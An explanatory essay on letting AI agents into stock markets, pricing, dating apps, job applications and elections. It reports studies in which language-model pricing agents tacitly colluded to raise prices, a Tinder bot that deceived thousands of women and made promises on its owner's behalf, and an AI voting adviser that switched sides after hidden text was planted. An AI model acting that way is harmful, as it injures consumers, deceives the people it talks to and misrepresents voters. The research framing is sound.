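Stock exchanges admitted automated traders decades ago, while online shops are still arguing about which agents to let in. Many of these traders are simple bots rather than AI agents. Exchanges had little reason to reserve trading for people, because a share price usefully summarizes what buyers will pay and sellers will accept, whether people or programs place the orders. Programs also helped lower the cost of trading, which investors wanted.

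### Cheaper trading

A dealer might offer to buy a share at $45.88 and sell it at $45.92. Investors pay this gap, called the spread, to trade immediately. It has to cover what the dealer loses to better-informed people.

Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed the best quotes by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then automated the quotes in stages between January and May, starting with six large companies. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) used the staging as a natural experiment, comparing shares that already had automated quotes with shares still waiting for them. They couldn't see whether a computer had sent an order, so they measured automated trading by the number of electronic messages. That number rose by about 50% in the most active shares.

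The cost of trading shares in the largest companies fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). On a $1 million trade, that saves $17 out of an average cost of about $367. The cost also fell for medium-sized companies, but Hendershott and colleagues found no clear effect for small ones. Dealers' revenue rose even though spreads narrowed, because they lost much less to better-informed traders. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that programs were quicker to withdraw outdated quotes.

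The saving is small, but it comes from automating a single step. Automatic quotes also gave human traders faster information, so programs may not have caused all of the saving. An exchange that banned programs would still have lost some of it, and brokers could have evaded the ban by typing in orders a program generated.

### Racing to trade on public news

Suppose a dealer in London is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when a price change in Chicago makes them worth £10.05. Whoever buys them before the dealer withdraws the offer makes £50. This is latency arbitrage, profiting by reacting first to news that everyone can see.

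Ordinary market data record completed trades but not orders that arrived too late, so researchers could not tell how often traders raced. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) analysed 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed orders. The messages covered 43 days in 2015 and the 350 largest British companies. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

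The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2.

Dealers recover their losses by charging everyone a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of trading in London, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. An ordinary saver loses only about 53p on a £10,000 trade. But firms spend heavily on microwave links and buildings next to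 exchanges to gain a few microseconds, which makes prices no more useful to anyone else.

### Removing the value of speed

Traders race to submit orders first because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges instead collect orders and hold an auction at regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second, with a single price for all trades in each auction.

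In the example above, suppose firm A can react to the news in 10 microseconds, firm B in 20 and the dealer in 30. Under the current rules, A always wins and makes £50. With an auction every 100,000 microseconds, the result depends on when the news arrives:

| Time from news to next auction | Who reacts in time | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 microseconds | Nobody | No one profits from the news | 0.01% |
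| 10 to 20 | A | A may buy at £10.00 and make £50 | 0.01% |
| 20 to 30 | A and B | They bid the price up to about £10.05, which the dealer receives | 0.01% |
| Over 30 | A, B and the dealer | The dealer withdraws the offer | 99.97% |

A's advantage is now worth at most half a penny per piece of news, so A has almost no reason to pay for a faster connection. Programs can still trade, and investors wait at most a tenth of a second. Like Amazon's rule for late auction bids, this makes speed less valuable without excluding anyone.

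As a milder remedy, the American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. During the delay, it updates "pegged" orders, whose prices follow the best quotes on other exchanges, so a fast trader can't easily buy from them at an outdated price. But the delay also applies to a dealer's instruction to cancel an ordinary order, so by itself it doesn't help the dealer cancel before a fast trader buys at the outdated price.

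### The flash crash

Automated trading can also fail suddenly. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts trade in Chicago and track the S&P 500 index of American shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report's finding that the program was meant to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

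Trading volume was a poor guide to how many contracts other people wanted. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders, who use very fast programs, exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. If such trading doubles the volume, a program set to sell 9% of volume doubles its sales even though there are no new buyers.

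At 2:45:28 an automatic circuit breaker stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and began to recover.

Some individual shares kept falling despite the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder offers as low as a penny that dealers never expected anyone to accept. In testimony published by the Los Angeles Times (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, said that people would probably have prevented trades at such absurd prices. The SEC banned stub quotes later that year.

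High-frequency traders' share of the blame is less clear. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in an early draft that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. In the published version, they reported only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. High-frequency traders and slower dealers bought during the fall, but together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A person selling by hand might well have stopped when the price collapsed, but a program with a minimum price would have stopped too.

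### Knight Capital and the controls on trading firms

In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code incorrectly, and some orders on 1 August triggered a defective function left in its system for years. The software no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. The SEC (2013) found that it sent over 4 million in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Courthouse News reports that Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

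Since 2010 an SEC rule had required brokers to control such risks. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, the first penalty under the rule. Knight had no adequate procedures for testing new code, no check comparing outgoing orders with customers' orders, and no automatic limit on its total exposure. A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the exchange. With a limit of $200 million, Knight would have lost about $14 million, assuming its losses grew in proportion to its positions.

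Firms can also have a stop switch, which cancels a program's orders and blocks new ones, but someone has to realise it is needed. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Automatic limits are therefore safer, with the switch as a backup.

European Union rules in force since 2018 require firms to test their trading algorithms, tell regulators that they use them, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Firms must also label each order with the algorithm that produced it, much as a signature on a web request identifies the agent that sent it.

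These controls are easier to enforce than a human-only rule would be. Exchanges accept orders only through member firms that they know and can suspend, so they need to know only which firm is responsible for each order, not whether a person or a program chose the trade.

### High prices without an agreement

Controls on each firm may miss harm that arises when several programs all work as intended. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $20, to 100 customers a day. If both charge $40, each sells 50 and makes $1,000. A shop that cuts its price to $39 gets all the customers and makes $1,900 that day, a gain of $900. But if its rival responds with a price war that wipes out both shops' profits for even one day, the shop loses $1,000, more than it gained. Two sellers who expect this can keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

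In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which means they tried different prices and learned which ones bring the most profit over time. Two such programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for several rounds, then gradually raised them again. The practical danger seemed limited, because the programs needed long training and competitors could easily exploit them.

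Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent and told it to maximise long-term profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion. They quickly set prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-term profit, total profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The 2026 version reports that the results hold for GPT-5.2.

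Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. They reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so such reasoning was at least part of the cause.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of each product to sell divided the market between them.

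The results depend heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Agents that set a price every round after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and chose a mix of prices to use over the next 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines the price.

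These are simulations, and real markets have more sellers and less predictable customers. But *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a study that found algorithmic collusion in a real market. Fish and colleagues cite another study in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other firms, although the adopters may differ in other ways.

Competition law is poorly suited to this problem because it mainly forbids agreements, and two firms that separately buy pricing agents have not made one. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share, so it doesn't cover agents that each firm runs for itself. The US Justice Department has pressed companies to understand their software. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official there, warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance."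 That may encourage firms to supervise their agents, but it doesn't make a high price illegal if the agents reached it independently.

Letting only people set prices would not solve the problem either. Fish and colleagues describe research in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others were more eager to undercut their competitors.

### Keeping agent markets apart

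*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes limiting how freely markets where agents trade with each other connect to the human economy. It presents the flash crash as a warning of what could happen if the connection is too open. Among other measures, it suggests a separate currency for agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under regulation and some human oversight. If prices in the agent market collapsed, these exchange controls might slow the spread of losses to people's savings.

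The paper expresses doubt that anyone could keep the agent and human economies fully apart, and suggests that a completely sealed agent market would be useless anyway, since an agent that books a holiday has to pay a real hotel. No single company or government controls how open the boundary is, because that depends on everyone's choices together. If one bank keeps its agents behind exchange controls and a rival lets its agents spend customers' money directly, the rival offers a more convenient service, while much of the damage from a crash would fall on other people. The paper therefore predicts that a large, open agent economy will emerge by accident unless companies and governments coordinate to prevent it.

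## Dating apps and job applications

Economists call dating and hiring matching markets because people in them care who they are matched with and must be chosen in return, whereas someone buying shares doesn't care who sells them. People looking for a partner or a job can't buy a match at the going price, so they write to each other. A message shows some interest, partly because it took time to write.

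### When messages cost nothing

Suppose 200 men and 200 women use a dating app, and each man is keen on ten of the women but would accept a date with any of the 200. Writing takes effort, so he writes only to those ten and ten others. The average woman gets 20 messages, ten of them from men who are keen on her, and has time to read them all.

Now suppose every man has an agent that writes his messages. Each agent writes to all 200 women, because one more message takes the man no effort and might lead to a date. Each woman gets 200 messages, but still only ten from keen men. If she has time to read 20, she will see one of those ten on average.

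Economists call this congestion, and no man can fix it alone. If he goes back to writing ten careful messages by hand, the women still read only one in ten, and he has given up his chances with everyone else. A woman's own agent could read all 200 messages and pick the men who seem to suit her, but it would struggle to tell which of them are keen, because a man's agent can express interest in 200 women equally convincingly.

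### The man whose bot wrote to 5,000 women

Aleksandr Zhadan, a software developer in Moscow, began looking for a girlfriend on Tinder after a relationship ended in 2021. He later automated most of the work with a program built on OpenAI's language models. According to Gizmodo's *This Guy Used ChatGPT to Talk to 5,000 Women on Tinder*, the program liked the profiles of women who matched his preferences, chatted with 5,239 women and arranged over 100 dates. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian IT developer finds future bride on Tinder using AI* (2024) adds that the program discarded matches who had fewer than two photos, mentioned their zodiac sign or made pro-war statements.

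In December 2022 he matched with Karina Vyalshakaeva, who told Gizmodo that she had been talking to ChatGPT for the first few months. When she found out, she was shocked but not angry. The program later suggested that he propose. He did, and she accepted.

Most of this account comes from Zhadan himself. *One True Love*, a blog post about the case, calls the story "highly unreliable", and Novaya Gazeta Europe counts only 12 dates he arranged with the algorithm.

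Even if the story is true, it ended happily for only one of the women. If the others each spent ten minutes on the conversation, they unknowingly spent about 870 hours in total talking to a program. The program also made promises that Zhadan didn't know about. It told one woman that he would bring flowers and chocolate, and she was annoyed when he arrived with neither.

### What daters think of AI

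The dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute survey American singles every year. In 2025, 26% used AI in dating, according to Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges 300%*. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Changing Dating App Photos* (2026) reports that nearly 40% did in the 2026 survey, and 67% of Gen Z, the youngest adults.

StudyFinds' *The Surprising Reason 1 In 4 Singles Would Reject Their Perfect Match* (2026) reports that 48% of the 4,952 singles sampled had not been on a date in the past year, so AI use among people who are dating may be higher still. But the figures for AI use include people who only asked a chatbot to improve their profile, so they don't show how many let an agent chat for them.

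In the 2026 survey, 30% of American singles objected to someone using AI for all their conversations, and 34% called AI-altered profile photos a deal-breaker. If Zhadan's matches had felt the same way about AI conversations, about 1,570 of them would have objected to his program.

In spring 2026, Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, surveyed about 1,000 singles aged 18 to 39. *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* reports that 47% viewed AI in romantic contexts negatively, but 64% could see it helping them date. About a quarter thought it might help them start a conversation, and a similar share thought it might help keep one going. Match Group has a commercial interest in AI dating features. The 47% and 64% results are compatible, because people can want help with a message and still dislike receiving one that a machine wrote.

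### Help with wording, secret agents and agreed screening

Someone who asks a chatbot for an opening line and sends it is using assistance, because they still choose whom to write to and read the reply themselves. This does little harm, and an app could hardly stop it, since the line can be copied from another window. Hinge's own Prompt Feedback tool, introduced in 2025, comments on members' profile answers but doesn't write them.

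An agent does more harm when it chats for a man without the knowledge of the woman he matched with. She may tell it private things she meant only for him. She may also be using the conversation to judge whether he is safe to meet, and an agent that is always patient and polite will hide a bad temper. The case for a human-only rule is strongest here, because she hasn't agreed to talk to a machine and the deception affects a decision about her safety.

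Dating apps' rules have not always directly covered AI agents that chat for members. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Match Group did not explicitly ban AI programs. Tinder's community guidelines have long forbidden outside apps that swipe automatically, as Zhadan's program did, but that ban does not clearly extend to chatting. Bumble has let members report AI-generated photos since 2024. A clearer rule would bar agents from sending messages as a member unless the recipient knows.

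If both people agree to let their agents talk first, nobody is deceived. Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, has described a future in which people's AIs chat with each other to check compatibility, according to Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*. Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, is building an AI matchmaking service called Overtone, which is meant to offer "highly curated introductions" instead of profiles and swiping. Match Group is among its investors, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026). There is little reason to ban such services, although there is still no proof that they make good matches.

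### The case for agents in matching markets

*The Coasean Singularity*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, the time and effort people spend finding, assessing and dealing with each other. A dating app or freelance site offers thousands of possible matches, and an agent can consider them all, while a person can look at only a few.

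Agents might also make better matching methods practical. In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, everyone on one side of the market proposes to their first choice. Each person on the other side provisionally keeps the best proposal and rejects the rest. Those rejected propose to their next choice, and this repeats until no rejected person has anyone left to ask. No two people would then both prefer each other to the matches they got.

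This method requires each person to rank everyone they might accept, and few people will rank 5,000 strangers. An agent could rank them from a few paragraphs about what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents could ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the employer can infer something from the question. If every applicant's agent asked every permitted question, the employer would learn nothing about an applicant from being asked.

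The agent has to know its user well, though. According to a theoretical result by the economist Annie Liang, summarised in Strange Loop Canon, meeting two people in person is better than searching any number of AI versions of people if enough traits matter. This is because small errors about each trait add up faster than the benefits of a wider choice. Agents may therefore be good at checking whether two people live in the same city and both want children, but worse at predicting whether they will like each other.

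### A simulation in which everyone has an agent

Strange Loop Canon also describes a simulated market in which customers looked for contractors. Each customer cared about six attributes to different degrees, and a match formed only if it was good enough for both sides. Customers either filled in a standard form or described what they wanted in their own words, which software interpreted. They then either messaged contractors one after another or let the platform assign matches.

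Letting customers describe their wishes to an AI improved matches in every case. Most of the benefit came from the AI interpreting what customers had written, and its follow-up questions added little. Central assignment worked best when each message took a lot of attention, because it needed fewer messages.

But when every customer had an agent to message contractors, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare, which accounts for search costs, fell by 88%. Customers had previously received 48 replies for every 100 requests. With agents, they sent 500 requests and received 10 replies, so the total number of replies fell by about four-fifths, and each customer's chance of getting one fell too.

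Adding prices recovered most of the loss. The size of the collapse depends on how many requests the simulated contractors could handle, and real contractors might cope better with good agents to sort their requests. Prices also suit plumbing better than dating, because most people don't want to choose whom they meet by who pays the most.

### Face checks

Dating companies mostly enforce their rules by checking that members are real people who look like their photos. The member takes a live selfie, and software compares it with the profile. According to Tech Times UK, Seeking.com introduced such a check in January 2025 and says it caught 53,000 scammers that year, many of them posing as people invented entirely by AI. Match Group reported in 2025 that Tinder's version had reduced members' exposure to suspected bad actors by about 60%. Neither figure shows how many fake profiles passed the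 check.

A check may also miss partly fake photos. Tech Times UK describes a woman on Hinge whose match had allegedly put an AI-generated version of his own face on pictures of other men. Software that only compares faces might accept those pictures.

A perfect face check would not have stopped Zhadan, because he was a real man looking for a real relationship. As Shahidi and colleagues point out, a person can log in and then launch an agent. Tinder began testing World ID in Japan in 2025. World ID scans a person's iris to establish that they are a distinct human, but it has the same weakness.

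An app has to look at behaviour to find agents. An account that holds 300 conversations at once, or replies within seconds all night, is probably automated. An agent that handles five conversations in the evening could easily pass for its user. The app would therefore catch the agents that waste the time of the most people but miss many that deceive only a few.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

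Employers have long used cover letters to judge how suitable and interested an applicant is. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why such signals can work. If good workers can produce a good signal more easily than weak workers can, only the good ones will think it worth the effort. AI undermines this by making a good letter almost equally easy for everyone to write.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Workers on the site apply for short online jobs by bidding a price and writing a brief letter. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the writer had responded to the particular job. Letters copied almost word for word from a worker's earlier application got no credit for responding to the job.

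| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that a better letter was worth | $26 | $15 |
| Better letters predicted a five-star result | Yes | No |

A "better letter" here means one that scored one standard deviation higher. The later figures, except the number of applications, cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when employers had had time to adjust.

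Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application usually wrote better letters and were more likely to do the job well. Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among workers who used it, those who spent the least time on their letters tended to get the highest scores. A good letter was no longer evidence of effort, and employers gave it less weight.

Most of the rise in applications came from more workers competing for each job. The average worker's applications rose only from 10.4 to 12.8 in the later period. AI may have drawn in some of the additional workers, but Galdin and Silbert's figures can't show how many. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, and passed over about 46, up from 17.

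Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT, then removed the letters to estimate who loses when letters become worthless. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost jobs to cheaper rivals once they could no longer show they were better. Employers could still see reputation and other facts about each worker, but these explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

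Average wages fell by 5% in the model, while employers ended up slightly better off because lower pay more than made up for worse workers. This is worrying for good freelancers, since employers would have little reason to fix the problem. But this is an extreme case. Real employers still valued a better letter at $15, and they could start using other evidence, such as a short test.

Banning AI-written letters would be hard to enforce fairly. The site would need text detectors, which have wrongly flagged many essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written, and far more of its workers come from India than from any other country.

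### AI applicants and interviews

Some companies have tried to present AI agents as job candidates. LinkedIn removed at least two profiles that the start-up Marketeam had created for AI "co-workers" and marked as open to work, 404 Media reported. Marketeam did not hide that the profiles were AI, so they were in effect adverts for software. Removing them protects people who use the site to find other people, and the start-up can still advertise elsewhere.

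Agents that apply in a real person's name are harder to deal with. Shahidi and colleagues note that it can be rational for each person to have an agent send applications in bulk, even though employers then struggle to find the right candidate. An employer can't tell from a tailored application whether the applicant has read the job description.

Many employers therefore focus on keeping AI out of interviews, for the same reason as in exams. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told applicants in 2025 that they could use AI to refine an application but not in live interviews unless it said otherwise. Google's chief executive said the same year that the company would hold at least one round of interviews in person. But if the job involves working with AI all day, the employer may learn more by letting candidates use it and watching how they work.

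Employers also use AI to interview people. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which job seekers interviewed by AI could have better outcomes than those interviewed by people. An employer that uses AI interviewers has little basis for calling it rude when a candidate sends an AI to the interview. It can still insist on seeing the candidate's own work, because it is hiring the candidate.

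### Caps, paid signals and early meetings

A cap on messages would solve the problem in the example of the 200 men. If each man can write to only ten women, he will probably choose his ten favourites. Each woman then gets ten messages on average, all from men who are keen on her, and it matters much less whether an agent wrote them. Some men might avoid the most popular women to save their messages for better chances, but the women could at least read everything they received.

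A cap works only if each person has one account. Face checks can help an app spot the same face on several accounts, though they can't show who is typing. Hinge has long given free members only a few likes a day, but it sells subscriptions with unlimited likes. At eight likes a day, Zhadan would have needed almost two years to match with 5,239 women, even if every one had liked him back.

Caps are harsher on job seekers than on dating app users. Someone out of work may need to send fifty applications, and a limit of ten a month could keep them unemployed for longer. The limit would have to be fairly high, or apply only to applications that ask for special attention.

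Charging for messages also discourages people from sending them to everyone. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore costly signals, for instance by charging for each post. On Freelancer.com, a fee of $1 per application would have cost the 63 applicants for an average job $63 in total, while the average winning bid was $108. Many would stop applying, as intended, but some of them would be good workers who were short of money. A ten-cent fee would be much easier to afford and might still stop an agent from applying for a thousand jobs.

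A site can avoid favouring richer people by giving everyone the same small number of signals. The economists Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tested this with a Korean dating company. Most participants got two virtual roses to attach to their proposals, and a rose raised the chance of acceptance by about 20%. The American Economic Association lets new economists send two signals of interest to employers. An AI agent could choose where to send a rose but could not make more, so a rose would still show that the sender had given up the chance to send it to someone else.

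Meeting early helps because an agent cannot attend a date in person. Damona Hoffman, a dating coach, told Gizmodo that she favours shortening the time between matching and meeting. Her advice is consistent with Liang's result, but some women will reasonably want to know more about a stranger first. They would learn more from a short video call than from a week of messages that an agent might have written.

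Employers can't always meet everyone either. Spending fifteen minutes with each of 63 applicants would take almost 16 hours, which is too long for a $108 coding job. A freelance site would need a cap on applications or a limited number of signals to produce a shortlist before any interviews. For a permanent post, an employer might well spend 16 hours on interviews, and could then give the cover letters very little weight.

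## Elections and public consultations

An election office must count every valid ballot and give each one the same weight, so it cannot ignore ballots the way an employer can ignore cover letters it no longer trusts.

An AI could vote, stand for or hold office, campaign, or send comments and petitions to the government. Election law nearly everywhere reserves voting and office for people, but software already campaigns and comments on a large scale.

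### Agents that vote

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that citizens train personal software agents on their own views. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* explains that the agents would negotiate and approve laws, and might eventually replace politicians. A voter today has to choose between whole party programmes, even if she likes one party's tax policy and another's schools policy. An agent could take a position for her on each law.

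*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict people's policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from a set of 67 drawn from the two main candidates' programmes. AI models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that assumed everyone always picks the proposal from the candidate on their own political side. That rule is easy to beat, but the models were GPT-3.5 and five small ones, all far weaker than today's.

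If AI agents always marked ballots exactly as voters would have, the election result would be the same either way, and it may seem pedantic to insist that voters fill in their own ballots.

A vote is a decision, and a prediction is only evidence of what someone would decide. A registrar may be certain that a couple will both say yes, but they aren't married until he asks and they answer. Likewise, a flawless opinion poll wouldn't put anyone in office. The winners of an election may govern people who voted against them because those people had an equal part in the decision, which a forecast wouldn't give them.

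Citizens take part in elections and public consultations because they have a stake in the result and equal standing with one another. They will pay the taxes and live under the laws that result, and each citizen's vote counts as much as a professor's, even if the professor knows more. An AI agent acting for a citizen will not live under those laws, and its only standing comes from the citizen it represents.

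Citizens need to see that an election treats them as equals. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that voting makes equality concrete because everyone can understand how officials count the ballots. An AI system infers what people want in ways they can't readily check, and it bears no responsibility if it infers wrongly. The paper is mainly about AI that would replace elections. If personal agents cast ordinary ballots instead, officials could still count one ballot per citizen, but voters might not know why their agents chose as they did.

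Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* adds that taking part in politics teaches people to govern themselves. Tocqueville defended juries for this reason, although he thought judges were quicker and made fewer legal errors. Relying on an agent might even make the agent less accurate, because people who stop following politics may soon have no opinions for it to predict.

The legitimacy argument won't persuade someone who values democracy only for its results. Lechterman points out that such a person would have to accept rule by AI if it reliably governed better. That person also has no special reason to want an AI agent that copies a voter's choices, and should prefer one that votes better than the voter does. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) examines the choice between an AI representative that follows people's wishes and one that judges their long-term interests.

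### The case for delegates

Supporters of AI delegates reply that citizens already delegate nearly everything. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, notes that ordinary representation leaves a "legitimacy gap" because decisions are made for people rather than by them. A personal agent might narrow the gap, since it would answer to one citizen, while a representative might answer to 50,000. The Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* includes a proposal in which a citizen's digital twin would tell her before each vote how it planned to vote and why, and she could correct it.

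This is a good reply if she reads the message and agrees with it, because she has then decided for herself, but it is much weaker if she ignores the message. Suppose a million people have agents that are right 95% of the time, and 900,000 of these people never check. Their agents would cast 45,000 votes that they didn't want. If the mistakes were random, they would mostly cancel out, but if they all favoured one of two candidates, they would shift the margin by 90,000 votes.

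Some evidence suggests that AI agents' mistakes would favour some parties over others. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of German voters, a language model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample. An expert model recommended it to 20%, and only 15% reported voting for it. The language model almost never recommended two of the smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Even so, just over half of the respondents would have voted for a party closer to their views on tax and spending, immigration and climate change if they had followed its advice. But people also vote on competence and trust, which an agent that matches policies will not take into account.

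Agents can also be inconsistent or easy to manipulate. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports that a model's prediction of one person's vote varies between runs, so researchers may ask it several times and take the majority answer. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andy Hall describes an agent he built to advise him on shareholder votes. It correctly opposed a politically charged proposal at Microsoft, but switched sides when he added hidden text that falsely claimed wide support from investors. Hall warns that if many voters relied on AI advice, campaigns would test the wording of ballot measures against the major AI models. In a Stanford class described in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, thirty students built AI legislators, and one agent voted against its student's preferences on every issue.

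Developers may fix these faults, but the legitimacy argument doesn't depend on them. The best reason to want AI delegates is that many voters guess. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, with a 128-page guide, and dozens of local contests. An agent that had read everything would probably represent a voter better than the voter's own guess in an unfamiliar judicial race.

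But a voter can get most of this benefit by asking an AI for advice and then marking the ballot herself. An election office has no way to forbid this kind of assistance and little reason to try. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) similarly argues for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions but using them to improve public debate.

Paper ballots make it fairly easy to keep AI agents from casting votes, because a person has to show up or sign an envelope. Enforcement is harder in Estonia, where citizens can vote online with an identity card and PIN codes, because an agent that had both could presumably cast the vote. Estonians can vote again later, which protects voters who were pressured but doesn't stop anyone from willingly giving an agent their card and codes.

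The argument also applies only to citizens' votes. Hall reports that JPMorgan is replacing outside advisers with an AI system for shareholder votes on $7 trillion of clients' assets. Shareholder votes are allocated by shares owned, so a rich investor has more of them than a poor one, and delegating them doesn't violate anyone's equal standing.

### AI candidates

Before the 2018 Russian election, the chatbots Alisa in Russia and SAM in New Zealand attracted attention as would-be politicians. In 2024, two men got on election ballots with campaigns based on the idea of an AI politician.

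Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make all his decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter, and therefore a real person, could run for office. Miller was a qualified voter, so local officials treated him as the candidate and left him on the ballot. He got about 3% of the vote in the primary.

In Britain's July 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could talk to an AI version of him at any hour, and he promised to vote in Parliament the way local people chose on the AI Steve website. He came last with 179 votes. The Electoral Commission had said that if he won, Endacott himself would be the member of Parliament.

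Officials in both places applied the existing law without having to decide anything about AI. A human candidate may promise to follow a chatbot, just as he may promise to follow his party. Voters can remove him if the advice is bad, and prosecutors can charge him if he takes a bribe. Neither protection would exist if the ballot listed only the software. Lechterman adds that the job includes negotiating compromises, managing staff and meeting constituents, which the chatbots of that time couldn't do unaided.

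### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella had previously helped citizens obtain documents on a government website. Rama said that moving decisions on public contracts to Diella would make them free of corruption.

The opposition called Diella's appointment unconstitutional, since ministers have to be people. But the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella is legally closer to a tool of his office than to a member of his cabinet.

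A program that scores bids against published criteria could be useful. Although the program itself can't take bribes, the people who write the criteria and maintain it can. In December 2025, prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerned the agency's own contracts, not Diella's decisions, but it shows why a losing bidder needs a named official whose decision they can appeal, and giving Diella the title of minister makes that official harder to identify.

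### Fake comments

American agencies must let the public comment on most new rules before adopting them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

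In the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality rules, both supporters and opponents of the rules submitted millions of fake comments without needing modern AI. Broadband companies paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced over 8.5 million comments against the rules, or about 49 cents each. The contractors hired to get people's consent mostly fabricated it. A 19-year-old student used a program to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under invented names.

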